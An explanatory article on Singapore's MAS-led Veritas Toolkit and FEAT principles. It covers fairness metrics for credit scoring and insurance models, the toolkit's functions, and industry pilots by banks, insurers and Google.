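# The Veritas Toolkit: Singapore's open-source software for testing AI in finance

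## From the FEAT principles to open-source software

The Veritas Toolkit is open-source software for testing AI models in banking and insurance. A data scientist can run it on a trained model, such as one that scores loan applicants, to measure whether the model treats groups of customers differently and see which inputs most affect its predictions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, led the Veritas consortium, the group of financial and technology firms that built the toolkit. Version 1.0 came out in February 2022 and version 2.0 in June 2023.

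Claims about Veritas are easy to misread because the name refers to a methodology as well as the software. In 2018 MAS published 14 principles for the use of AI in finance. The consortium then wrote the Veritas methodology, a set of questions and guidance for judging an AI system against those principles. People answer most of the questions in writing, and the software supplies some of the numbers used in the answers.

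### The 14 principles

FEAT stands for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. According to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (2018), a reprint of the regulator's announcement of 12 November that year, MAS developed the principles with a committee of senior industry figures. David Hardoon, then MAS's chief data officer, and Hsieh Fu Hua, co-founder of the firm PrimePartners, co-chaired the committee. The principles are voluntary guidance for firms' internal governance. They apply to any "AIDA" system, MAS's term for one that uses artificial intelligence or data analytics to make or support decisions. This definition includes ordinary statistical credit scores.

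An annex to FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reproduces all 14. Four of them deal with fairness, and the consortium later numbered these F1 to F4:

- **F1:** A firm does not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups through AIDA-driven decisions, unless it can justify those decisions.
- **F2:** A firm justifies any use of personal attributes (characteristics of a customer such as sex or marital status) as inputs to the decision.
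- **F3:** A firm regularly reviews its data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to minimise unintentional bias.
- **F4:** A firm regularly reviews the decisions themselves, so that models behave as it designed and intended.

F1 and F2 allow a bank to treat two groups unequally, and to use a customer's sex as a model input, provided it has a justification. Nearly all the difficulty in applying these principles lies in establishing that justification.

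The other ten principles mostly concern a firm's conduct. Under the ethics principles, a firm keeps its use of AIDA in line with its own code of conduct and holds machine-driven decisions to at least the standard it sets for human ones. The five accountability principles require an appropriate internal authority to approve the use of AIDA. They also require the firm to answer for the models it buys as well as those it builds, keep management and the board aware of its use of AIDA, give customers a channel for questions and appeals, and consider relevant, verified data that customers supply for a review. Under the transparency principles, a firm tells customers that it uses AIDA and, on request, explains which data it used, how the data affected the decision and what the consequences may be.

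### The gap the consortium had to fill

A bank that wanted to comply in 2018 would have struggled to apply F1, because it was unclear exactly when a group is "systematically disadvantaged" and what would justify the disadvantage. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute that helped write the methodology, describes the problem in *Fairness assessment framework for AI systems in finance*. Researchers had by then produced many mathematical fairness measures, each based on a different idea of fairness, and governments and companies had produced hundreds of sets of principles. Little connected the measures to the principles, and the FEAT principles did not specify which measure, if any, a bank should use.

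Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness* (2022) reports that MAS began the work by asking, if society demands that a bank's AI be fair, "what is the bank to actually do?" The bank can't look up the right fairness measure, because people disagree about what is fair. The institute gives an example from hiring, in which one employer sets quotas to offset past discrimination and another hides applicants' gender from the people who choose. Both employers can call the result fair and both have reasoned defenders, but they will hire different people. A data scientist who picks a fairness measure for a credit model is taking a side in a similar dispute, whether or not they notice.

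MAS announced the Veritas project in November 2019. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore partners financial industry to create framework* (2019) lists 17 founding members: MAS, the technology investor SGInnovate, the accounting firm EY and 14 financial institutions. They set out to give firms a "verifiable" way to build the principles into their systems, and MAS promised open-source tools from the start. MAS planned to begin with customer marketing, risk scoring and fraud detection. By May 2020, it had narrowed the first phase to fairness metrics for credit risk scoring and customer marketing, according to Mondo Visione's *"Fairness Metrics" To Aid Responsible AI Adoption In Financial Services* (2020).

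### The fairness methodology of January 2021

The first phase ended on 6 January 2021 with two white papers and some code, which MAS announced in a release carried by Mondo Visione as *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Veritas Document 1 contains the methodology, and Document 2 applies it to case studies. The consortium had 25 members by then, but a smaller group wrote the documents: the Gradient Institute, the AI firm Element AI, EY, the banks HSBC and UOB, and the Singapore innovation arm of the insurer IAG.

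The assessment has five parts. Jamieson and Lai, in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*, a summary for clients of a Singapore law firm, list them as follows:

- **A:** set out what the system is for and the setting in which it works
- **B:** check the data and the model for bias that nobody intended
- **C:** measure how far the system puts any group at a disadvantage
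- **D:** give reasons for each personal attribute that the system uses
- **E:** look at how the firm monitors and reviews the system

Part A comes first because everything later depends on it. For example, a firm can't meaningfully measure disadvantage in part C until it has written down what the system is for and what a fair outcome would look like. Part D leaves room for using personal attributes such as nationality, which may surprise readers who expect a fair system to ignore them. Jamieson and Lai describe a simulated HSBC case on loan marketing in which leaving nationality out of the system would have led to more rejections of foreign applicants, so there was an argument for keeping it in.

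The five parts contain 18 questions, with long guidance on how to answer them. Li names three roles in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a set of slides from MAS's AI Development Office: the developer who builds the system, the deployer who uses it, and the assessor. The people responsible for designing, building and running the system answer the questions. They set the scope, adapt the assessment to the case, gather the information, choose and justify their measures, then run the analysis. An independent assessor reads the answers and judges how far the system is in line with the fairness principles. No single pass mark applies to every system.

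"Independent" seems to mean independent of the team that built the model, not necessarily of the bank. Li describes the product as a self-assessment report with feedback from internal stakeholders, followed by external reporting.

Three design choices shape the method. The first is that a system's owners must "stake a claim" by stating what fairness should mean for that system and how they will measure it, preferably while they are still designing it. They must then produce evidence that the system meets the claim. The Gradient Institute argues that a method meant for every AI system in an industry cannot prescribe one measure of fairness, because each measure reflects its own ethical stance. At that point, no jurisdiction had made a particular measure compulsory.

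That could have left owners with only a list of formulas, so the second choice has them start with the harms and benefits the system may cause and the people it may affect, and work out a measure from those. In an invented case about marketing personal loans, the team reasoned that a bank whose advertising causes someone to take a loan bears some responsibility for what follows. The resulting measure, which a standard list of metrics would probably not include, compared the default rate of customers the marketing had brought in with that of customers who had come on their own, both overall and for groups at particular risk.

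The institute acknowledges that most standard measures treat all harms as equal, even though a cancelled credit card is a nuisance to a wealthy customer and can be a disaster for someone short of money that month. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how to weigh the harm of a wrongly refused loan against the benefit of a granted one.

The third choice keeps the workload manageable by matching the effort of an assessment to the system's risk. A large bank may run hundreds of models, many of them small experiments, and could not fully assess them all. A firm can sort its systems by their complexity, their autonomy, the damage their mistakes could do and the number of people they affect, and it can exempt a model that only informs future research. Banks already grade their models by financial risk, and the consortium meant the fairness questions to fit into that routine. Swiss Re, the reinsurer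 that helped revise the methodology a year later, says firms should also consider the cost of the assessment itself.

### Can a firm set itself an easy test?

The obvious objection to letting owners define fairness for themselves is that they could choose a definition that hides a disparity. A lender whose model approves far more men than women could say it cares only about error rates, which happen to appear similar for both, and pass with full documentation.

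The Gradient Institute responds that the methodology separates two questions people usually treat as one: what would be fair in the situation, and whether the system does what its owner claims. An expert can settle the second question from the evidence in the assessment. The first stays open, but the owner has to write down an answer, and if the firm shares that part of the assessment, customers, ethics panels, regulators or the public can challenge it.

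This is a good answer, but it depends on firms publishing their assessments. Jamieson and Lai point out that the methodology imposes no mandatory duties, so the institute could only hope that firms would publish. The institute's own account shows why they might not. The team built its case studies on synthetic and open data because a real assessment reveals a system's objectives, performance and customer profiles, which a bank wants to keep from competitors and may have to keep private by law. Banks therefore have strong reasons to withhold the material that outsiders would need in order to criticise an easy objective. An unpublished assessment still has some value as a dated statement of what the bank meant by "fair", which an internal auditor or a supervisor can ask to see.

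### From case-study code to version 2.0

The written methodology ran ahead of the software at every stage.

| Date | Written material | Software |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Fairness methodology and case studies (Documents 1 and 2) | Python code for two case studies |
| February 2022 | Methodologies for all four FEAT areas, with case studies (Documents 3, 3A, 3B, 3C and 4) | Version 1.0, for fairness |
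| June 2023 | White paper on pilots at seven firms | Version 2.0, for fairness and transparency |

The 2021 code was specific to its two examples, credit scoring and customer marketing. The consortium left the work of turning it into a general tool to the second phase, when it also took on insurance and the three remaining FEAT areas. By February 2022 it had grown to 27 members and, according to MAS's release on Mondo Visione, it published five white papers that month. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI* lists Document 3 as the one covering the FEAT principles as a whole. The set also includes a checklist for firms to use while they develop an AIDA system.

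Separate teams wrote the parts. Swiss Re and the consultancy Accenture refined the fairness methodology (Document 3A). UOB, the insurer AXA and Accenture wrote the ethics and accountability methodology (3B), which adds quantitative measures of a firm's ethical practices to the qualitative checks firms already made. Standard Chartered, HSBC and the AI company Truera wrote the transparency methodology (3C), which helps a firm decide whether it needs to explain a model's predictions, how fully, and whether to people inside or outside the firm.

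Accenture and Bank of China were the main developers of both versions of the software. Version 1.0 automated the fairness metrics, displayed the results and offered plug-ins for a firm's own IT systems. Its entry on the public index of Python packages, PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit*, describes only a tool for fairness assessment. MAS was already planning to bring the toolkit into a government framework for testing AI in any sector, which became AI Verify. The consortium had 31 members by the release of version 2.0 on 26 June 2023.

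Both versions carry the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use, copy, change and redistribute the code for free, including for commercial purposes. Contributors also license any of their patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe. A firm that passes the code on must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files it has changed. The code comes without a warranty. Firms do not have to publish their modifications, which may matter most to a bank because it can adapt the toolkit to its internal systems in private. The Singapore bank OCBC chose to share its changes anyway. iTnews Asia's *OCBC tweaks MAS-led Veritas project's open-source toolkit* reports that they made the code run faster and were added to the public version.

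### Does version 2.0 cover all four areas?

MAS and the package's developers appear to disagree about which FEAT principles the toolkit covers. In a 2023 release, carried by Mondo Visione as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Releases Toolkit For Responsible Use*, MAS states that version 2.0 includes assessment methodologies for ethics, accountability and transparency, and an improved one for fairness. Yet on PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit* page for version 2.0.2, the developers call veritastool a "diagnosis tool" for fairness and transparency. Every function they list there either belongs to one of those two areas or measures the model's performance.

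The consortium's plans explain most of the difference. Li's outline of the second phase lists three technical documents, one on fairness, one on ethics and accountability, and one on transparency, but only two pieces of source code, neither of them for ethics and accountability. Judging from the principles, this is probably because those questions are harder to test with software. A program can compare approval rates if it has a model's predictions and the customers' attributes, but it cannot determine from the same data whether the board knows about the model or whether a rejected applicant had a way to appeal. A person has to answer those questions, and someone else has to check the answers.

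MAS's statement is accurate for the Veritas methodology, which has covered all four areas since 2022. The narrower description is accurate for veritastool, which gives a bank no ethics or accountability result. It is unconfirmed whether the consortium also issued a separate questionnaire program for those two areas. The phrase "diagnosis tool" would fit one of two paired programs, but neither MAS's 2023 release nor the package page mentions a second one. The later edition for AI Verify is still labelled "fairness and transparency" on PyPI. The AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond* describes governance checklists that accompany the combined test libraries.

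## Testing a credit-scoring model with the toolkit

The veritastool package comes with sample data and a tutorial on credit scoring. In the tutorial, a bank checks whether its model treats customers differently by sex or marital status. The user loads the data and the model, chooses settings and calls up to seven functions. The fairness results mostly belong in parts C and D of the assessment, where a firm measures disadvantage and justifies its use of personal attributes.

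### What the user supplies

By the time a data scientist opens the toolkit, the bank has already built its model and has a set of customers to test it on. PyPI's tutorial for version 2.0.2 loads the following:

| Input | Meaning in credit scoring |
|---|---|
| True outcomes | Whether each test customer repaid |
| Predictions | The model's yes or no for each test customer |
| Probabilities | The score behind each yes or no |
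| Training and test data | The customer records, with outcomes for the training set |
| Model | A logistic regression, a standard method that turns weighted inputs into a probability |
| Groups | The privileged and unprivileged group for each personal attribute |

For both sex and marital status, the tutorial treats code 1 as the privileged group and code 2 as the unprivileged one. The column names match a public data set of credit-card customers in Taiwan, in which 1 means male or married and 2 means female or single. The test covers only the attributes the user lists, so it does not assess fairness by nationality unless the bank includes that attribute.

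Small choices about how to group customers can change the result. The version 1.0 tutorial on PyPI moved everyone with marital status code 0 or 3 into group 1 before testing. The later tutorial lists only codes 1 and 2, so customers with other codes are in neither group.

The bank also needs data on the personal attributes it wants to test. A lender that never asks about marital status, perhaps because it wants to be fair, can't use the toolkit to check whether married and single customers fare differently.

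True outcomes are harder to obtain because, as Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) point out in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, a lender observes defaults only among the people it lent to. If loan officers used to turn away creditworthy women, those women are missing from the test data, and a model can look fair on the customers who remain.

The tutorial's code takes the predictions from a stored file but fits a new logistic regression for the explanations. A bank that copies this pattern should check that both come from the same model, because otherwise the explanations won't describe the model whose fairness was measured.

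### Three fairness metrics and a worked example

Most fairness metrics compare a rate between two groups, and they differ in which people the rate includes. In the formulas below, P(approved | woman) is the share of women the model approves.

- **Demographic parity** compares approval rates among all applicants: P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man).
- **Equal opportunity** compares approval rates among people who would repay: P(approved | would repay, woman) = P(approved | would repay, man).
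- **Predictive parity** compares repayment rates among people the model approves: P(would repay | approved, woman) = P(would repay | approved, man).

Real models rarely approve two groups at exactly the same rate, so testers often use a ratio. FixOut's *Fairness Metrics* divides the unprivileged group's approval rate by the privileged group's. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and a ratio below 1 means the model approves the unprivileged group less often.

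Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply for a loan. Of these, 400 men and 250 women would repay it. The model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, whatever their sex. (These figures are invented.)

| | Men | Women | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 360 | 225 | |
| Approved, would not repay | 20 | 50 | |
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 76% | 55% | 0.72 |
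| Approval rate among repayers (equal opportunity) | 90% | 90% | 1.0 |
| Repayment rate among the approved (predictive parity) | 94.7% | 81.8% | 0.86 |

A common threshold for such ratios comes from the 1978 US federal employment guidelines, which Hurlin and colleagues quote. The guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a bank applied this employment rule to all three ratios here, the model would fail on demographic parity and pass on the other two. Even if the bank truthfully reported that men and women who would repay have the same chance of a loan, a critic could point out that women get loans at less than three-quarters of the men's rate.

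The men look worse off by another metric, the false omission rate, which in this example is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists this rate among the measures in its own fairness tests. The model refuses 120 men, 40 of whom (33%) would have repaid, and 225 women, 25 of whom (11%) would have repaid.

A better model wouldn't remove the conflict, because the two groups repay at such different rates. To match the men's approval rate of 76%, the bank would have to approve 380 women. Only 250 women would repay, so even if the bank predicted repayment perfectly, at most 66% of the approved women would repay. The bank could instead lower the men's approval rate to 55%, but then it would refuse at least 125 men who would have repaid. Hurlin and colleagues cite proofs that some fairness definitions are mathematically incompatible.

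The conflict also appears in real data. In 2018, Verma and Rubin applied 20 fairness definitions to one logistic regression on German credit data, and the model satisfied about half of them. *A Human-centric Approach to Fairness in AI*, which the blogger timlrx wrote as a finalist in a MAS competition on the FEAT principles, describes the test.

Hurlin and colleagues cite a comparison of fairness metrics that recommends "separation" for credit scoring because it accounts for the different costs of the two kinds of error. Separation requires equal approval rates across groups among people who repay, as equal opportunity does, and also among people who don't. The invented model meets both conditions.

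That seems a sensible starting point for a bank that worries about turning away good customers, but it takes the repayment figures as given. Perhaps fewer women repaid because the bank had charged them higher interest. A model could then pass this test and still perpetuate the disadvantage. timlrx prefers to call all these measures "equivalence metrics", since they can show that two rates are equal but not that the equality is fair.

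### How the settings choose a primary metric

The toolkit calculates many metrics but highlights one as the primary fairness metric. The user can specify this metric, such as equal opportunity in the version 1.0 tutorial, or let the software choose it. PyPI's sample command for the AI Verify edition uses the second option by setting the metric to "auto".

The automatic choice appears to depend on three settings. PyPI gives example values without defining them, so what follows is a reading of their names:

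- `fair_concern` is about whom the firm wants to treat equally. The tutorial's value is "eligible", which suggests people who qualify for the loan.
- `fair_priority` is about whether the firm cares more about sharing out a benefit or avoiding a harm. The tutorial's value is "benefit".
- `fair_impact` is about how much the decision affects the customer. The value is "normal" in the current tutorial and "significant" in the first one.

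On this reading, "eligible" and "benefit" would lead to equal opportunity, which measures whether people who deserve a loan get one. The version 1.0 tutorial is consistent with this, since it uses those two values and names equal opportunity as its metric. AI Verify has a separate but similar "fairness tree". According to the AI Verify Foundation, the user selects one to three desired outcomes, records the reasons and answers a final set of questions, and the tree then selects a metric.

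An automatic choice saves time, but the system's owners still have to justify it. In the invented example, a data scientist who kept the tutorial's values would probably see the ratio of 1.0 highlighted. The 0.72 would be elsewhere in the table, where a busy manager might miss it.

The fourth setting, `fair_threshold`, determines how large a gap the bank will accept. The tutorial sets it to 80, which looks like the four-fifths rule. But PyPI doesn't give the formula, so the toolkit's calculation may differ from the 80% test in the worked example.

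The version 1.0 tutorial used a threshold of 0.43, which would be very lenient on either of the obvious interpretations. As a minimum ratio, it would let a bank approve 90% of the men who would repay and only 39% of the women. As a maximum difference, it would allow 90% and 47%. The threshold is probably a sample value, and a bank that copied it would have trouble justifying it.

Any fixed cut-off is also less reliable for small groups. If the test data contained only 20 women and the model approved 11 of them, their approval rate would still be 55%, but two more approvals would raise the ratio from 0.72 to 0.86 and turn a fail into a pass. Hurlin and colleagues recommend formal statistical tests over such rules of thumb because the tests allow for chance variation.

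A model can also pass a fairness test with a small gap between groups that later grows. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (2025) warns that small biases can build up as people and algorithms learn from each other. A lender that retrains its model on its own past approvals runs a similar risk.

### Measuring the gap

The `evaluate` function computes the performance and fairness metrics and shows them in a table or an interactive chart. The choice of performance metric can also change how the groups compare. In the invented example, plain accuracy is 88% for men and 85% for women, but balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on repayers and on non-repayers, is 85% for both.

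The table shows the size of the gap in this test data. The bank's justification for the gap, if it has one, belongs in the written assessment.

The table can also miss a gap because the tutorial lists sex and marital status as separate attributes. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of four groups and approves 80 married men, 40 single men, 40 married women and 80 single women. Men and women both have an approval rate of 60%, and so do married and single people. Every ratio is therefore 1.0, even though married women get loans half as often as married men. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Tests* describes a different tool that compares combined groups, such as married men and married women.

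Averages also provide little information about individuals. As timlrx notes, forcing a model to equalise group rates can lead to worse outcomes for some people in those groups. The metrics also give every wrong refusal the same weight, a problem the Gradient Institute warned about in fairness measures generally. The invented model wrongly refuses 10% of both the men and the women who would repay, so it satisfies equal opportunity even if the men can easily borrow elsewhere and the women can't.

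The `tradeoff` function shows how performance and fairness trade off. AI Verify Foundation's *Introduction* says the Veritas tests help users assess this trade-off "across thresholds". The threshold here is presumably the score at which the bank approves a loan, not the fairness threshold of 80. A bank can use the result to judge how much accuracy it would lose by narrowing the gap.

Accuracy only roughly indicates how much money a lender would lose by making its model fairer, since a defaulted loan usually loses more than a good customer who was turned away would have earned. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) compared fairness methods on seven real credit data sets and measured the scoring models' profitability as well as their predictions. A bank would want to add a similar profitability calculation of its own.

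### Finding the cause and reducing the gap

`feature_importance` tests the personal attributes by "leave one out" analysis, which usually means removing one attribute from the model's inputs and measuring how the results change. The version 1.0 output covers both performance and fairness. If removing sex narrows the fairness gap and barely affects accuracy, the bank will struggle to justify keeping it as an input. If accuracy falls sharply or the gap widens, the bank has some evidence for keeping it.

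Removing an attribute doesn't guarantee that the model stops responding to it. Hurlin and colleagues tested several scoring models on a database of retail borrowers and found unfairness when the models used gender as an input. Without gender, most of the models passed, but some highly non-linear ones still failed. Such models can combine other inputs into a substitute for gender. Training settings also strongly affected fairness, so a bank that retunes its model should test it again.

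The `root_cause` function deals with this by ranking the variables that contribute to the bias. An input near the top is worth investigating, though it may be a legitimate sign of credit risk. Looking only for inputs that correlate with sex would not be enough. Using their own method, Hurlin and colleagues traced unfairness to some variables that correlated strongly with gender or default and others that correlated only weakly with either.

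`mitigate` then tries to reduce the gap. It offers three methods, which PyPI names without describing. The names correspond to standard techniques:

- **Reweighing** gives some training records more weight than others, so that sex and repayment are no longer linked in the data from which the model learns.
- **Correlation removal** adjusts the other inputs so that they no longer carry a linear trace of the personal attribute.
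- **Threshold change** leaves the model alone and moves the approval cut-off, often to a different score for each group.

Separate cut-offs are the easiest of these to apply, but they may be the hardest to defend because a man and a woman with the same score could get different decisions. A lower cut-off for women would raise their approval rate, but the bank would have to justify using sex as a factor under principle F2.

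Mitigation usually reduces accuracy. On their data, Hurlin and colleagues found that giving every applicant the same value for a single troublesome variable, without retraining the model, could make the model fair while preserving its overall predictive performance. This method did better than methods that re-estimated the model. It is not among the three options in the toolkit's tutorial, but `root_cause` could help a bank find a variable to try it on.

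### Explaining the model and saving the results

Version 2.0 added `explain`, which runs the transparency analysis. The toolkit's PyPI page lists four kinds of result but not the algorithms that produce them. openEuler's *python-veritastool*, a Linux package of the software, requires the `shap` library. This suggests that the toolkit uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the model's inputs.

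A local explanation shows how each input affected the prediction for one customer. The tutorial uses the customers in rows 20 and 40 as examples. This is the most useful output when a refused applicant asks for an explanation. A global explanation shows which inputs matter most across many customers. The tutorial's settings appear to limit it to a sample of 1,000 customers and to display only ten inputs.

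Partial dependence shows how the prediction changes with one input, averaged over the values of the others. The tutorial uses the customer's credit limit as that input. Permutation importance shuffles one input among the customers and measures how much worse the model performs. A large drop in performance means the model relies heavily on that input.

All four describe the model's behaviour, which may differ from how the world works. Even if predicted repayment rises with the credit limit, raising someone's limit won't necessarily make them more likely to repay. When two inputs carry much the same information, shuffling one may barely affect the model's performance because the model can still use the other, so both can look unimportant. Varying one input alone can also create customers who are unlikely to exist, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous credit limit.

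Finally, `compile` runs any of these functions the user skipped and saves all the results in the model artifact, a JSON file. The edition for AI Verify can convert this file to its own format. An assessor can read the artifact without running the model again, but still needs the owners' written reasons for choosing the groups, the metric and the threshold.

### Other kinds of model

The package includes example notebooks for several other uses. One tests a marketing model that selects existing customers for a call about a loan. This "uplift" model estimates how much the call would change a customer's behaviour. Another tests an insurance underwriting model used to decide whether to offer someone a policy. Others are general examples for models that sort customers into more than two classes and for regression models, which predict a quantity.

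A bank whose model isn't written in Python can follow a notebook that tests a credit-scoring model built with LibSVM, an outside machine-learning library. The same notebook adds a custom metric, which a firm would need if it wanted to use its own measure, such as the comparison of default rates in the loan-marketing case. Another notebook shows how to create a new use case.

The PyPI page for the AI Verify edition lists neither of these notebooks among its examples. Its sample command also labels the credit-scoring data as a regression use case but sets the model type to classification, which appears to be a mistake. Banks may want to check that line before copying it.

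## What banks, insurers and Google did with it

The Veritas consortium first tried its methodology in 2020 on credit scoring and loan marketing, which the package's notebooks also cover. Nearly all the trials that followed over the next three years tested the written methodology, and fewer firms have described running the software.

| Published | Firms | AI system | Area assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
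| 2021 | HSBC, IAG Firemark Labs, Gradient Institute | Marketing of personal loans | Fairness |
| 2021 | UOB, Element AI | Credit scoring | Fairness |
| 2022 | Swiss Re, Accenture | Life insurance underwriting | Fairness |
| 2022 | UOB, AXA, Accenture | Customer marketing and insurance fraud detection | Ethics and accountability |
| 2022 | Standard Chartered, HSBC, Truera | Credit scoring and customer marketing | Transparency |
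| 2023 | Swiss Re | Insurance underwriting | Transparency |
| 2023 | Google | Detection of fraudulent payments in India | FEAT methodologies |

### Loan marketing and credit scoring

MAS split the first trials between two teams, according to Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics*. HSBC, Firemark Labs and the Gradient Institute took customer marketing, and UOB and Element AI took credit scoring.

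The marketing team used synthetic data to test its default-rate measure for personal loans. The team also looked at foreign nationals, whose loan applications lenders had approved less often in the past. As Jamieson and Lai explain, a system that learns from those decisions could disadvantage foreigners again. One remedy was to adjust the system's threshold for foreign nationals. HSBC suggested monitoring each campaign with an analysis beforehand, checks on the system's output during the campaign, and a review by senior managers at the end.

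The default measure counts a loan as a possible harm, while the nationality analysis counts it as a benefit that foreign nationals were missing. A bank needs to look at both, because if it only corrected the shortfall in approvals, it might lend to more foreign nationals but leave more of them unable to repay.

Jamieson and Lai don't report how many more rejections foreign nationals would have faced if the system had ignored nationality. HSBC (2021) announced that it had "successfully concluded" the work but reported no findings.

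UOB and Element AI worked on credit scores for unsecured lending, or loans without collateral. Johnson Poh, then UOB's head of enterprise AI, told DigiconAsia that the bank wanted metrics that "could be used as an industry benchmark". The first phase's methodology doesn't provide a benchmark in the usual sense, because it lets each system's owners choose their own measure, so two banks can both follow it and produce results that can't be compared. Veritas Document 2 covers both the credit-scoring case and HSBC's, but Jamieson and Lai's summary of that document discusses only HSBC's.

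### Swiss Re's underwriting test

Swiss Re's trial is the easiest to follow because the reinsurer has described the objective, the metric, the result and the fix. Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI* uses synthetic data and a hypothetical insurer that wants to sell life insurance to its existing customers in Singapore. A model assesses the customers' risk and selects those who qualify for simplified underwriting, a quicker route to a policy.

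The insurer's fairness objective is that the false negative rate, the share of qualifying customers who aren't offered the quicker route, should not differ by more than 20% between groups. Swiss Re tested this for ethnicity and gender. It found no major differences between ethnic groups, but the result for gender fell outside the limit, with men potentially worse off than women at a similar level of actuarial risk.

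The hypothetical insurer then weighed the loss in performance and set a different threshold for each gender, which brought the ratio back within the limit. A real insurer would have to justify making gender part of the decision.

Swiss Re based its 20% limit on the four-fifths rule, but the limit works differently here. The original rule compares the rates at which groups are selected, whereas Swiss Re compared the rates at which qualified people miss out. Some invented figures show how much this matters:

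| | Qualified women left out | Qualified men left out | Ratio of errors, men to women | Ratio of offers, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 10% | 13% | 1.30 (fails) | 0.97 (passes) |
| Poor model | 60% | 70% | 1.17 (passes) | 0.75 (fails) |

A 20% limit on errors is therefore stricter for accurate models than for poor ones. A firm that copies Swiss Re's threshold should check how often its model makes mistakes before treating a pass as reassuring.

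By the time it described the trial, Swiss Re had helped insurers in South East Asia launch similar products, with four models in production. The published test covers a made-up insurer, not those four models. Swiss Re also listed some issues it wanted the industry and regulators to clarify. One is that privacy rules encourage firms to hold as little personal data as possible, while testing fairness by ethnicity requires knowing customers' ethnicity. Another is whether fairness requirements for AI should match those for decisions made without it.

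In 2023 Swiss Re examined underwriting again, in a transparency assessment. According to MAS's release on Mondo Visione, this work produced lessons about the value of transparency to customers and insurers, but the release doesn't list them.

### Ethics, explanations and Google Pay

MAS named the remaining trials in its releases without giving their results, although Veritas Document 4 contains the 2022 case studies.

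UOB, AXA and Accenture applied the ethics and accountability methodology to customer marketing and insurance fraud detection. Li's slides label the first case as banking and the second as insurance, so UOB presumably supplied the marketing case and AXA the fraud case. In its January 2021 release on Mondo Visione, MAS had explained the interest in fraud detection by saying that insurers use a lot of resources to find suspicious claims and that AI could help. Fraud detection is a sensible place to test accountability, because an honest customer whose claim is flagged by a model needs someone to appeal to.

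Standard Chartered, HSBC and Truera applied the transparency methodology to credit scoring and marketing. FinTech Futures reports that Truera co-led the transparency group. Standard Chartered was also a partner of Truera outside the consortium. Its *Partnering with Truera to tackle unjust bias in AI assisted decision making* describes software that finds the variables behind a risk score and looks for seemingly neutral ones that stand in for race or gender. Truera therefore had a commercial interest in the subject of the guidance it was helping to write. Readers of the methodology should know this, although it doesn't make the guidance wrong, and a company that builds such software knows what is feasible.

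Google applied the FEAT methodologies to its fraud detection system for Google Pay in India. It also compared its own AI principles and processes with the methodologies. This work suggests that a technology company can use the methodologies outside Singapore. MAS's release doesn't report how often Google's system blocked legitimate payments, or whether it did so more often for some groups than others.

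### Seven firms fit the methodology into their own rules

A case study can show that a team is able to answer the questions once. In the next round of pilots, firms tried to make the questions part of their normal governance. Seven took part: the banks BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Standard Chartered and UOB, and the insurer Singlife. The consortium published their experience in a white paper in June 2023, and MAS's release on Mondo Visione picks out three lessons:

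- A firm needs a consistent and robust framework for responsible AI across the countries where it operates.
- The amount of governance should depend on the risk of each use of AI.
- The financial sector's new AI professionals need training and good working practices.

The lesson about risk repeats a choice the methodology's designers had already made, so the pilots support that choice more than they add to it. The lesson about countries is more informative. Standard Chartered or HSBC can't easily use one set of fairness questions in Singapore and another elsewhere, and Swiss Re had also asked for clarity on assessments that cross borders. All three lessons are about how firms organise themselves, so a customer can't learn from them whether a pilot found an unfair model.

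BNY Mellon, DBS, OCBC and UOB, four of the seven firms, also pilot-tested version 2.0 of the software. HSBC and Standard Chartered were not among them, though MAS thanked both for supporting the development of version 1.0 in its 2022 release on Mondo Visione.

timlrx, in *Building a Responsible AI Solution*, describes some of the practical difficulties. For MAS's Global Veritas Challenge, his team interviewed staff at UOB, BNY Mellon, Standard Chartered, Google and MAS. Data scientists often wrote their documentation hastily at the end of a project, and it soon stopped matching the code. They also didn't know which fairness metrics suited a given business problem, so they either tried everything ("spray and pray") or skipped the analysis. The people checking their work sometimes lacked the technical knowledge to see what harm a model could do.

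The toolkit helps with part of this by choosing a metric automatically and saving results, but an assessor still needs the expertise to challenge that choice. timlrx's team built its own tool, VerifyML, which combines tests with documentation that business staff can edit. It was one of the contest's three winners.

### Who still uses it?

There appears to be no public count of the firms that regularly run the Veritas Toolkit or of the models they have tested with it. Only weaker evidence of various kinds is available.

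Consortium membership is the weakest evidence that a firm uses the toolkit, since some members only advised or reviewed drafts. A pilot is better evidence because the firm had to assign staff to it, but a firm can finish a pilot and never use the software again.

OCBC offers the best evidence of hands-on use. After version 1.0 came out in 2022, the bank made its own copy of the code and built it into the systems its data scientists use to develop models. iTnews Asia reports that the original software took about an hour and 40 minutes to compute fairness on a data set of ten million rows, and that OCBC cut this to ten minutes. Andrea Pisoni, the bank's head of data science, explained that developers test a model repeatedly as they change it, so a calculation that takes hours each time would be impractical.

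OCBC also had to get internal approval to release the changes, since it had never made any of its code public before, and Pisoni said it was working on further speed improvements. A bank is unlikely to go to this trouble for software it doesn't intend to use. But this was in September 2022, nine months before version 2.0, and he didn't say how many of the bank's models had gone through the tests.

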